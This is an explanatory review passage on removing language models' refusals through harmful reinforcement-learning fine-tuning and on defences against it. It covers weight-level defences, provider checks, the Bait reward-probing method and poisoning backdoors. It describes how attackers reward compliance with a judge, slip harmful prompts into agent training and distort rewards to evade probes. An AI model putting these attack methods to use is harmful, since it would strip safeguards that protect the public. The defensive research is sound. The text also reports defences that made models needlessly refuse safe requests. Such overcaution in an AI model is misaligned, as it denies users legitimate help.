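The further training greatly reduced false acceptance on Llama and partly reduced it on Qwen, but it did not bring back refusals of harmful requests. Compliance on the harmful-request tests fell from 74.4% to 73.6% on Qwen and from 80.7% to 75.6% on Llama, and verified harmful success fell by similarly small amounts.

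On Llama, either kind of refusal can change without the other. Abliteration removed refusals of harmful requests but left the model about as willing as before to question an invented entity. The further training restored that willingness but left the model harmful. Joad and colleagues found a corresponding division in activations, where the directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals based on a model's limitations.

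Harmful RL seems to have removed both because its reward doesn't favor keeping either. The judge favors answering every training request, so the model never scores higher by declining. This explanation is plausible but not established, and SFT produced almost the same rates of false acceptance without any reward.

It is less certain that the further training restored the model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge. Llama's final rate of 2% is well below its original 16%, and a model that denied the existence of everything unfamiliar would do even better. Mixing questions about obscure but real things with the invented ones would show whether Llama had learned to tell them apart or only to deny things more often.

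## Defences built into the model's weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't filter an attacker's data or interrupt the training, so any protection must already be in the weights. Researchers designed most defences against fine-tuning to stop harmful SFT, and the ones tested against harmful RL did poorly. Two newer defences, reward neutralisation and TokenBuncher, target harmful RL directly. Their published results are much better, but those results come from the researchers who devised the defences.

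### Why a defence against SFT may miss RL

Rosati, Edkins and colleagues raised the problem in *Defending Against Reverse Preference Attacks Is Difficult* (2024). According to Liu and colleagues, they were the first to explore harmful RL, using DPO and the older PPO algorithm, and they found that it could do more damage than harmful SFT. Liu and colleagues also cite the paper as showing that defences which stop SFT attacks often fail against RL. *Token Buncher* cites it for the same conclusion but calls the experiments preliminary. The experiments didn't cover newer attacks that use GRPO and a judge model.

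Many of the existing defences rehearse the attack. During safety training, the developer works out how harmful SFT would change the model, then adjusts the weights so that this change achieves little or does damage. Booster, for example, simulates one step of training on harmful answers and penalises the progress that step makes. If $L_h$ is the SFT loss on the harmful answers and *g* is its gradient scaled to length one, Booster adds this term to the ordinary safety-training loss:

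$$\lambda\,\big[L_h(\theta) - L_h(\theta - \alpha g)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, α is the size of the simulated step and λ is the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much an attacker would gain from the step.

CTRAP also simulates a step of harmful training, but it trains the resulting model to output a meaningless fixed token in ordinary conversation. An attacker who continues the harmful training should end up with a useless model. SEAM sets the weights so that learning harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activations for harmful text towards random noise. T-Vaccine disturbs the activations in selected layers during safety training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

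These methods rely heavily on harmful answers that the defender has collected. An attacker who uses SFT will have different answers, but training on them probably pushes the model in a similar direction. Harmful RL has no fixed target answers, because it reinforces the model's own responses, which change during training. A defence could therefore make it hard to train the model on someone else's harmful answers but still leave it easy to reinforce harmful answers that the model generates itself.

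This explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, a model with one of these defences should resist SFT better than RL.

### Existing defences under harmful RL

Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine against both kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. They used their own 64 harmful requests and a mixed set of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples from the original T-Vaccine study.

| Attack data | Attack | ASR without T-Vaccine | ASR with T-Vaccine |
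|---|---|---|---|
| 64 harmful requests | Harmful SFT | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| | Harmful RL | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Mixed set | Harmful SFT | 72.3% | 66.4% |
| | Harmful RL | 97.7% | 98.5% |

Measured by the percentage-point change in ASR, T-Vaccine worked better against harmful SFT than against harmful RL on both sets. Liu and colleagues conclude that harmful RL is much more robust to the defence, and suggest that T-Vaccine even helped RL generalise on the mixed set. But RL's ASR rose there by only 0.8 points, or about seven of the 820 test responses, which could easily be chance.

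The result for the 64 requests is also hard to interpret, because RL's success rate began so close to 100%. T-Vaccine roughly doubled the share of requests on which SFT failed, from 15.7% to 30.4%, and tripled the share on which RL failed, from 3.1% to 9.8%. By that measure, it hindered RL at least as much as SFT. The test therefore gives only limited support to the idea that RL avoids a defence trained to resist SFT. With T-Vaccine, harmful RL still succeeded on at least nine requests in ten.

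The same researchers tested SafeLoRA, which is applied after an attack to remove the unsafe part of the weight change. On a scale from 1 to 5, the stronger of two versions lowered the mean harmfulness score from 4.81 to 3.12 after SFT and from 4.96 to 3.33 after RL. The drops are almost equal, as one would expect of a method that acts on the finished weight change and doesn't have to anticipate the attacker's method. But SafeLoRA can't protect a downloaded model, because the attacker would have to apply it.

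Feng and colleagues ran a larger test of four other defences on the same three models they used to compare RL with SFT. They attacked each defended model with four RL algorithms. The unsafe-answer rates below are averages over the three models and two test collections (HarmBench and StrongREJECT). Ability is the average of the same three tests as in the earlier comparison. The last column gives the share of safe requests that the models answered on XSTest, which measures needless refusal.

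| Defence | Unsafe answers before the attack | Unsafe answers after harmful RL | Ability before the attack | Safe requests answered before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 95.3% |
| RepNoise | 4.3% | 61.7% | 52.3% | 46.4% |
| CTRAP | 0.8% | 55.4% | 42.2% | 80.4% |
| SEAM | 4.4% | 56.6% | 40.2% | 44.4% |
| Booster | 0.1% | 52.8% | 45.4% | 72.7% |

All four defences made the models safer before the attack. After the attack, models with even the best defence gave unsafe answers more than half the time, and RepNoise made almost no difference. Feng and colleagues found that the protection disappeared within 50 updates.

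The last two columns suggest that these defences were not working as well as they could. They lowered the models' average ability by 12 to 24 points, and two of them made the models refuse more than half of the safe requests. Models in that condition would not be fit for release. Feng and colleagues ran the rival defences at their default settings, and tuning them for these models might have given better results. However, even such drastic changes to the models hardly slowed the attack.

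### Reward neutralisation

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) takes a different approach. Ordinary refusals often include extra content, such as an explanation of the danger or a suggestion of something else to try. A judge can rank refusals by this content, and reinforcement learning (RL) can use the ranking to train the model towards compliance. In one of Cao's examples, an undefended model began with a plain refusal that scored 0 out of 10 for harm. After 10 steps of harmful RL, it added general advice to its refusals and scored 2. After 20 steps, it complied and scored 9.

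Reward neutralisation trains the model to give very short refusals that contain no useful information. It uses GRPO with a reward that is highest for a bare refusal and lower for one with explanations or technical detail. If every response to a harmful request is a similar short refusal, the judge used in the attack will give them all about the same score, so the attacker's GRPO training has nothing to learn from.

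Cao describes the goal as a model whose expected reward stays low whatever reward the attacker chooses. The defence needs the stricter condition that responses in a group score alike, because a group with seven refusals and one compliant response has a low average reward but still gives GRPO a strong signal.

Cao trained three models separately on two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, using 60 to 80 requests for each. The attack then used 20 new requests per subject. A separate model scored the responses for harm from 0 to 10, and the attacker also used those scores as the reward.

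| Model | Defence | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| | reward neutralisation | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| | reward neutralisation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | none | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| | reward neutralisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

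The undefended Llama and Ministral models collapsed within 50 steps. Undefended Qwen scored only 2.5 at step 50 and took until step 200 to reach 7.9, so Cao's statement that undefended models collapse within 50 steps does not hold for Qwen. The defended models never scored above 2.0.

The defended models may have scored low without refusing. The one late response Cao prints from a defended model is a meaningless phrase. The undefended model's response to the same request is barely coherent too, so the attack may have damaged both models. Neither would be much use to an attacker, but a developer would want to know whether the defence preserved refusals or only left the model broken but harmless.

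Cao reports no tests of ordinary ability or needless refusal, so the defence's effect on either is unknown. A model that has learned to reply curtly to anything resembling a biochemical hazard might also reply curtly to a chemistry student. Another limitation is that the defence is trained separately for each subject. Harmful RL on one kind of request weakens refusals of many others, so a developer would need to know how well protection in one subject survives an attack on another.

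### TokenBuncher

Feng and colleagues' defence, TokenBuncher, directly reduces the entropy of a model's responses to harmful requests. If the model gives each possible next token *v* the probability $p(v)$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v).$$

A model that chooses evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is about 0.008 and almost every response continues the same way, which again leaves GRPO nothing to compare.

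Feng and colleagues also prove a more general result. To simplify, treat a whole response as a single choice, with probability $\pi(y)$ for response *y*. Two independent samples are the same with probability $\sum_y \pi(y)^2$. The researchers show that the gradient with respect to the model's output scores, the numbers it converts into probabilities, satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_z J \rVert \le A_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \textstyle\sum_y \pi(y)^2} \le A_{\max}\sqrt{H(\pi)},$$

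where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. The middle expression depends on the chance that two samples differ. As that chance approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the attacker rewards. The gradient for the model's weights has the same limit multiplied by a constant.

The proof assumes that the reward is bounded and that the model is close to its starting point, so it applies best to the early part of an attack. The square root also makes the limit fairly loose, since the defender has to cut entropy by a factor of 100 to reduce the limit by a factor of ten. The result concerns an average, so one compliant response in a group can still produce a large update. This means the defender has to lower entropy on requests it has never seen.

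The first version of the defence failed on that last point. Feng and colleagues trained models to minimise entropy on a fixed set of harmful requests and then attacked them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the defence only reduced unsafe answers on StrongREJECT after the attack from 78.6% to 42.5%. Most responses during the attack received the same low reward, but some of the attacker's requests still produced compliant responses, which training amplified.

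**Entropy as a reward.** TokenBuncher therefore reduces entropy through reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to each harmful request, and the more predictable ones get a higher reward. Training on these samples also covers some of the rare responses that an attacker might find. On harmless requests, the reward instead penalises any departure from the original model, to preserve ordinary behaviour.

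The entropy reward depends only on how certain the model is, not on whether it refuses. A model that usually complied with a request could earn the reward by complying more consistently, so the method has to start from a model that already refuses most of the time.

**Random noise.** Low entropy alone leaves a second weakness, because the most likely alternative to a refusal may still be the start of a compliant answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time and gives 0.09% to a word that begins a compliant answer. That word has 90% of the remaining probability, so an attack that suppresses the refusal will make it the most likely opening. Feng and colleagues observed this pattern in the first version of their defence, where training had made the alternatives to the refusal less likely but kept their order.

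The second component, which they call Token Noiser, scrambles the alternatives. It trains the model towards a target that gives the refusing token $y^*$ nearly all the probability and divides a small share λ among the other tokens at random:

$$q(y^*) = 1-\lambda, \qquad q(v) = \lambda z_v \ \text{ for } v \ne y^*.$$

The random weights $z_v$ add up to one. In normal use, the model almost never chooses these tokens, so the noise has little effect. If an attacker pushes probability away from the refusal, much of it goes to arbitrary tokens and the responses turn into gibberish. The defence is meant to make the model useless if it can't keep the model safe. Training begins with the entropy reward and then alternates between the two components.

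### How well TokenBuncher works

After harmful reinforcement learning (RL), models protected by TokenBuncher gave unsafe answers 0.6% of the time on average, compared with 62.9% for undefended models. Across all four RL algorithms and all three models, the protected models' highest unsafe-answer rate in any single result was 1.9%.

Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher reduces the harmful score by 52.4%, compared with 2.7% for RepNoise and 10.1% for CTRAP. The first two figures are differences in percentage points, and the averages behind them include unattacked models. The CTRAP figure doesn't match the published scores, which give 8.4 points by the same calculation. Counting only attacked models, the reductions are 62.3 points for TokenBuncher, 1.2 for RepNoise and 7.5 for CTRAP. The three defences rank in the same order either way.

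On WMDP-Evil, the test of hazardous knowledge, the protected models scored 3% to 11% after harmful RL, compared with 41% to 65% for undefended models. The protected models' scores are well below chance, so they reflect refusals or unusable answers and don't show that the models lost the knowledge.

Ordinary ability fell only slightly. The average score on the three ability tests dropped from 64.0% to 63.8%, which the researchers report as a 0.3% loss relative to the original score. Scores on a test of creative thinking, which low entropy might have harmed, fell by the same proportion. Needless refusals rose slightly more, with the share of safe XSTest requests that the models answered falling from 95.3% to 92.7%. That is still a much smaller drop than RepNoise, CTRAP, SEAM and Booster caused in the same experiments.

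Developers also need to let users adapt open-weight models for legitimate purposes. A protected Qwen model learned arithmetic tasks about as well as the original, through both supervised and reinforcement learning. When the researchers attacked it after this training, it gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. It resisted attack equally well after preference training on ordinary conversations.

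The main experiments may overstate the defence's strength because the defender and the attacker both drew their harmful requests from BeaverTails. To check this, Feng and colleagues attacked a protected Qwen2.5-7B with requests from another collection. The defence held against standard requests and unusually worded ones. When the attack data differed much more from the defender's, unsafe answers rose to about 14% on both test collections, which is far below the rate for an undefended model but well above the main result.

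Adding some of that unfamiliar data to the defence's training brought unsafe answers back down to 0.5% or less. A developer can therefore close a gap it knows about before release, but this helps less with gaps discovered later, because people who have already downloaded the model will still have the old weights.

Feng and colleagues tried other changes to the RL attack, including a reward that targeted the defence's mechanism, and unsafe answers stayed at about 3% or lower. Combining harmful SFT with harmful RL could make a protected model about as harmful as an undefended one, but only with a severe loss of ability. Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher to defend against harmful RL, and they suggest combining it with a defence against SFT, such as SEAM. They caution that it isn't a "silver bullet" and that attackers may develop better methods.

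### When the attacker keeps training

An attacker who has the weights can train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines how longer training affects defences against harmful fine-tuning. The 15 defences it surveys follow two broad strategies. Some, such as Booster and RepNoise, are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others, such as CTRAP and SEAM, are meant to make the model lose its abilities as it learns that behaviour.

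Zloczower and colleagues argue that both strategies protect the model only against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps. The developer has to choose that limit before release, but the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Enough updates can change the weights more than the defence was designed to handle.

The researchers applied each of six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked every defended model with three versions of harmful SFT, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by a mean of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

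A defended model can easily count as more harmful than it was at release, because most started near zero and even the smallest rise, 0.022, counts. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference to how harmful the model became.

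Some of the other results were better for the defender. VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but it had already reduced the model's capability at release to 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose to 0.363 despite VAA, but capability had fallen from 45.5% to 25.5% by the end. That is close to what guessing would score on four-option questions, so an attacker would gain little from the model.

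These experiments used harmful SFT and didn't include TokenBuncher or reward neutralisation. The general argument applies to both, since nothing enforces either defence after release. But longer training may help an SFT attacker more than an RL attacker. In SFT, the example answers give the model a target at every step, whereas in RL, a model that always refuses produces no useful signal, so further steps help only if it eventually samples a response that scores better.

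Feng and colleagues' longest attack supports this distinction. It ran for five times as many updates as their main attack, and unsafe answers stayed below 2%. The extension was substantial, since an attack on an undefended model levels off after about 80 updates. However, the test covered only one model and a fixed attack budget, and Zloczower and colleagues make the same reservation about their own result for VAA on Zephyr.

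A defender could respond by rehearsing longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a method called PATCHER that does this. It simulates many steps of harmful SFT and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the model to respond safely both with and without that change:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

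Simulating a long attack for every defensive update would take too much computation, so PATCHER reuses each δ for many updates before calculating a new one.

In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR on AdvBench after one SFT attack was 18.2% with PATCHER, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. With different attack data, PATCHER lowered the ASR only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Rehearsing a longer attack therefore helped, but how much depended on the attacker's training data. Since PATCHER rehearses SFT, it may also share the earlier defences' weakness against RL.

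### Whether a higher cost is worth having

Feng and colleagues consider a defence successful if it makes harmful RL too slow for a realistic budget or if the attack ruins the model, so it doesn't have to resist every possible attack. Lowering the chance of a compliant response can slow the attack considerably. If that chance falls by a factor of 100, an attacker has to sample 100 times as many responses on average before finding the first one to reward. This could deter people with little money or expertise, even if it wouldn't stop a well-equipped group.

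These attacks need so little compute, however, that attackers may still be able to run them even if a defence multiplies that amount many times. The RL attacks in the TokenBuncher experiments took less than two GPU-hours each, so an attack ten times as long would take less than 20. Zloczower and colleagues cite an older guideline, from research on attacks against image classifiers and other models, that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

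The protection a defence can add is also limited. If the developer has published the base model too, an attacker can give it instruction training without refusals, so making harmful RL cost more than that brings no further benefit. Abliteration may be cheaper still, unless the defence also resists it. Only one attacker has to pay if they share the resulting model.

Making the attack harder is therefore worthwhile when the defence has few drawbacks for the developer and the model isn't dangerous enough to attract determined attackers. TokenBuncher is a reasonable precaution for such models because it has little effect on ordinary ability. It would be a weak basis for releasing a model that could cause severe harm without its refusals. Delaying an attacker may be more useful in a hosted fine-tuning service, where the provider can also check customers' training.

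### Tests by other researchers

The strongest results for reward neutralisation and TokenBuncher come from their own developers. Feng and colleagues didn't compare TokenBuncher with reward neutralisation, so their experiments don't show which works better.

Outside researchers have tested several of the older defences. Under harmful RL, Liu and colleagues tested T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA, and Feng and colleagues tested RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM. Under harmful SFT, outside researchers have tested all six defences in *A Few Steps Further*. The PATCHER study retested Vaccine, Booster and TAR, and found that none clearly improved on ordinary safety training. After one of the study's attacks, TAR had an ASR of 91.2% on AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for the model with no special defence.

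An earlier study by Qi and others had already questioned RepNoise and TAR. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it showed that changes as small as a different random seed or a different implementation of the training software could overturn the original conclusions. This is a reason for caution about TokenBuncher too, although its developers tested it more widely than most.

Outside tests can also be biased. Feng and colleagues and the PATCHER researchers were promoting their own defences, so they had more reason to tune those than the rival defences they tested. Liu and colleagues were demonstrating an attack, so they had a reason to want the defences to fail. Zloczower and colleagues had no competing defence to promote, and for four of the six defences they tested, they chose a version that balanced safety against capability. Their finding that protection usually erodes is therefore the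 least likely to result from careless testing, but they did not use reinforcement learning.

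## Fine-tuning services and the training of agents

A company that trains a model for a customer can inspect the job, stop it, or decline to run the finished model. With harmful RL it has no example answers to filter, but it can still examine the prompts and the model's responses during training. Whether it can also examine the reward function depends on the service.

### What the services accept and check

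OpenAI documented more safety checks than the other two providers discussed here. According to its developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, customers uploaded prompts and a grader, OpenAI's name for the reward function. The grader could compare text, run code or get a score from another model. OpenAI could read the grader because customers had to submit it. The service trained only o4-mini, a closed reasoning model from April 2025.

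OpenAI automatically screened the prompt files before training, then tested the trained model in 13 categories of harmful content. It blocked deployment if too many responses in any category failed. The guide doesn't mention a check on the grader, but a test of the finished model can detect lost refusals whatever caused them, including an honest customer's mistake. The AI Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* warns that the moderation could also obstruct some legitimate safety research.

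OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page scheduled o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026, so the reinforcement fine-tuning service appears to have no model left to train. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notices.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) still offered reinforcement fine-tuning in August 2026 through Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models that customers can train with GRPO: Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B. AWS announced support for the two open-weight models in February 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible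 APIs*.

AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes how customers can calculate rewards with a judge model that follows their own instructions, or with their own code, which may call outside services. If an outside service calculates the score, AWS may not be able to see how. Neither guide mentions screening prompts for harm, checking the reward, or testing the finished model's refusals, though AWS may do some of this without documenting it. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* mentions automated tests that flag fine-tuning jobs for possible conflicts with Anthropic's licence terms, but these presumably apply only to Anthropic's models.

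Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, trains open-weight models. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tinker manages the processors and saved versions of the model, while the customer directs the training in Python. The customer's program chooses the prompts and calculates the rewards, so Thinking Machines receives the scores but not the function that produced them.

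Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* require customers to follow an acceptable use policy and allow, but do not oblige, the company to monitor use through automated or manual review. The service was still running in July 2026, when the lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) set conditions for the company's own models, including modified versions.

Checks like these protect closed models better than open ones. If AWS or Thinking Machines turns a customer away, the customer can download gpt-oss-20b and train it elsewhere. A customer who wants to change the weights of o4-mini or Nova 2 Lite has to use the service of the company that holds them.

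### The added risk from agents

When a chat model stops refusing harmful requests, a person still has to act on its answers to cause harm. An agent, a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line, can take some of those actions itself.

*Bait*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Google DeepMind, examines how customers could misuse services that train agents. The customer supplies an environment, which consists of tasks and a reward function. The provider samples responses, updates the weights and hosts the finished model. A malicious customer could mix harmful requests with ordinary tasks and reward the model for complying with the harmful requests. An honest customer could also weaken refusals by accident with a badly designed reward. The environment sends prompts during training, so the provider may have no complete file to screen beforehand.

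The researchers tested the attack on Tinker using gpt-oss-20b. Across three collections of harmful requests, the average harmfulness score assigned by a judge model rose from about 2% to 67%. (The paper gives the starting average as 0.21, but the three scores it lists average 1.9.) The researchers say such an attack can cost as little as $20. In a separate demonstration, they attacked Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which then used tools to carry out a harmful request that the original model had refused. This single case shows that the attack can carry over to tool use, but not how often it does.

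A safety test designed for chat could miss harmful actions by an agent. OpenAI's service could train models to use tools, and OpenAI explains how a grader can score which tool a model calls and what information it passes. But all 13 categories in its safety test describe content, such as hate speech or instructions for illegal acts.

### How Bait probes a reward

The Bait defence tests a customer's reward function with responses that the provider already knows to be harmful. The provider first trains a separate "bait model" that answers harmful requests. During the customer's training run, it replaces some of the responses in a group with the bait model's responses to the same prompt, without revealing which ones. In the main experiments, it replaced 6 of 24. It then calculates what the researchers call the reward divergence:

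$$\delta = \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{bait}}) - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{model}}).$$

Suppose a harmful reward gives the bait responses an average score of 8 out of 10 and the responses of the customer's model, which mostly refuses, an average of 1. Then δ, the difference between the two averages, is +7. On an arithmetic task, where the bait model should do no better than a model trained for the task, δ should become negative as training proceeds.

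If δ is negative, training continues as usual. If it is zero or positive, Bait reverses the sign of every reward in the group, so training favours the responses the customer scored lowest, which are usually refusals. The bait responses never contribute to the update, so the customer's model doesn't learn from them.

The defence doesn't require access to the reward's code, so it suits services where customers calculate rewards themselves. However, the provider must control how responses are sampled. The researchers couldn't change that part of Tinker, so they tested the defence on their own system.

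They also prove a limit on how often Bait misses a harmful reward. If rewards lie between 0 and *C*, and a harmful reward produces an average divergence of β, then the probability of missing it in a group of *G* responses, of which *ε* are bait, is

$$p_{\text{miss}} \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,G-\varepsilon)\,\beta^2}{2C^2}\right).$$

In the example above, with 6 bait responses out of 24, the limit is 46%. Even with the largest possible divergence, the limit is 10%. With only one bait response, it exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the defence than the theorem is.

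### Results, false alarms and cost

The researchers tested Bait on five Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary tasks were arithmetic with two playing cards, shopping on a simulated website, and household chores in a text-based simulation. By default, a fifth of the prompts were harmful requests, and the model was rewarded for complying with them. The harmful scores below are a judge model's average ratings after training, and each result is the average of three runs.

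| Model | Ordinary task | Harmful score, no defence | Harmful score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Card arithmetic | 28.6% | 6.8% | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Card arithmetic | 37.1% | 9.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Card arithmetic | 13.9% | 8.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Card arithmetic | 11.2% | 7.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
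| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Household chores | 59.4% | 14.5% | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Online shopping | 61.1% | 22.0% | 62.0% | 61.1% |

Bait lowered the harmful score in every case and had little effect on what the models learned about their ordinary tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model had a harmful score of 6.75% before training, so the defence prevented almost all the damage. It worked about as well when the attacker used harmful requests from collections that the provider hadn't used to train the bait model.

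The smallest model's harmful score varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points on the shopping task. The paper doesn't report that model's score before training, so it's unclear how much of the remaining harmfulness came from the attack.

The same judge supplied the attacker's reward and measured the harm, which may have exaggerated the undefended scores and therefore the benefit of the defence. The experiments show that Bait can protect refusals while a model learns to act as an agent, but the harmful prompts came from collections of ordinary text requests, and no experiment tested a reward for harmful actions. The bait model might have to carry out harmful actions convincingly to detect such a reward.

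In the detailed analysis, Bait missed fewer than 10% of the groups scored by a harmful reward. It wrongly flagged as many as 75% of ordinary groups early in training, though this rate fell later. At first, almost every response to the card task scored zero, so δ was often zero and Bait flagged the group. These false alarms did little damage because reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing. A false alarm in a group with a few correct answers would penalise those answers, but the accuracy results suggest this wasn't a serious problem on these tasks.

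Bait increased training time by 3.8%. It also increased memory use per processor by 47%, from 99 to 145 gigabytes, because the bait model has to run alongside the customer's. The researchers suggest that better memory management could reduce the extra memory use.

They also simulated an attacker who knew about Bait and adjusted the rewards to hide the preference for harm. Bait then missed up to 30% of harmful groups, but the models became no more harmful than under the ordinary attack. Distorting the rewards also made them less useful for training, lowering the final harmful score from 28.6% to 18.9% even with no defence. Bait was weaker against this attack when each group contained only one bait response (a score of 13.7%) than when it contained six (6.2%).

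This is encouraging, but the researchers designed both the defence and the attack they tested it against, and they leave other strategies to future work. Bait also depends on the customer's model being less compliant than the bait model. If the customer's model already answers most harmful requests when training starts, the two sets of responses will score about the same and δ will provide little information about the reward.

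### What probing cannot settle

Probing shows which responses a reward favours, but not why the customer wants those responses or how the customer will use the model. A security company may train a model to find exploitable flaws in its own software. A poisons unit may need one that answers questions about lethal doses. Both would score a full technical answer above a refusal, as an attacker would.

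Suppose the poisons unit gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its model answers half the questions correctly and refuses the rest, for an average of 0.5. If the bait model answers 80% correctly, δ is +0.3 and Bait reverses the rewards. Correct answers now score lower than refusals, so the hospital's model learns to refuse more often. Unlike the early false alarms on the card task, this false alarm would directly undo the training the hospital is paying for.

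The false-alarm rates reported in the Bait experiments are weak evidence of how often this would happen to customers in medicine or security, because none of the ordinary tasks came from a sensitive field. For these customers, a provider could respond to a positive δ by pausing the job and asking questions, without reversing any rewards.

Another option is to vet the customer, as Amazon already does for a different purpose. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), organisations with approved business uses can change the moderation settings in four areas, including safety and security, but cannot change some protections, such as those for children. A similar approval process could distinguish a hospital from an anonymous customer who submits the same reward, though it would take staff time and could exclude small companies and independent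 researchers.

Testing the finished model on unrelated subjects would also help, because harmful RL on one subject tends to weaken refusals on others. A poisons unit doesn't need a model that will write hate speech, so losing refusals on that subject would be a problem even if the customer is honest. OpenAI's test could detect this wider weakening, but its category for illegal acts might still block a legitimate security model. The provider would have to set different limits for approved customers and decide how much risk to accept.

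### Poisoned data in an honest training run

Someone who tampers with the training data can weaken a model's refusals even when the person running the training doesn't intend it. *Backdoors in RLVR* reports that poisoning a small share of the data can plant a hidden trigger that weakens refusals, without changing the program that checks the model's answers or reducing the model's performance on harmless tasks.

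A trainer who inspects only the reward program could therefore miss the attack. Good results on ordinary tasks do not rule it out, and a safety test may not include the trigger. The trainer also has to check the data before using it, especially if it comes from public collections or outside contractors.

Checking a small sample isn't enough. If 1% of a large dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 examples has about a 37% chance of containing none of the poisoned ones. Screening every example automatically is safer, though it can miss examples that look harmless. Trainers should also record where each example came from, so that if they find a poisoned one they can remove everything from the same source and retrain the model.
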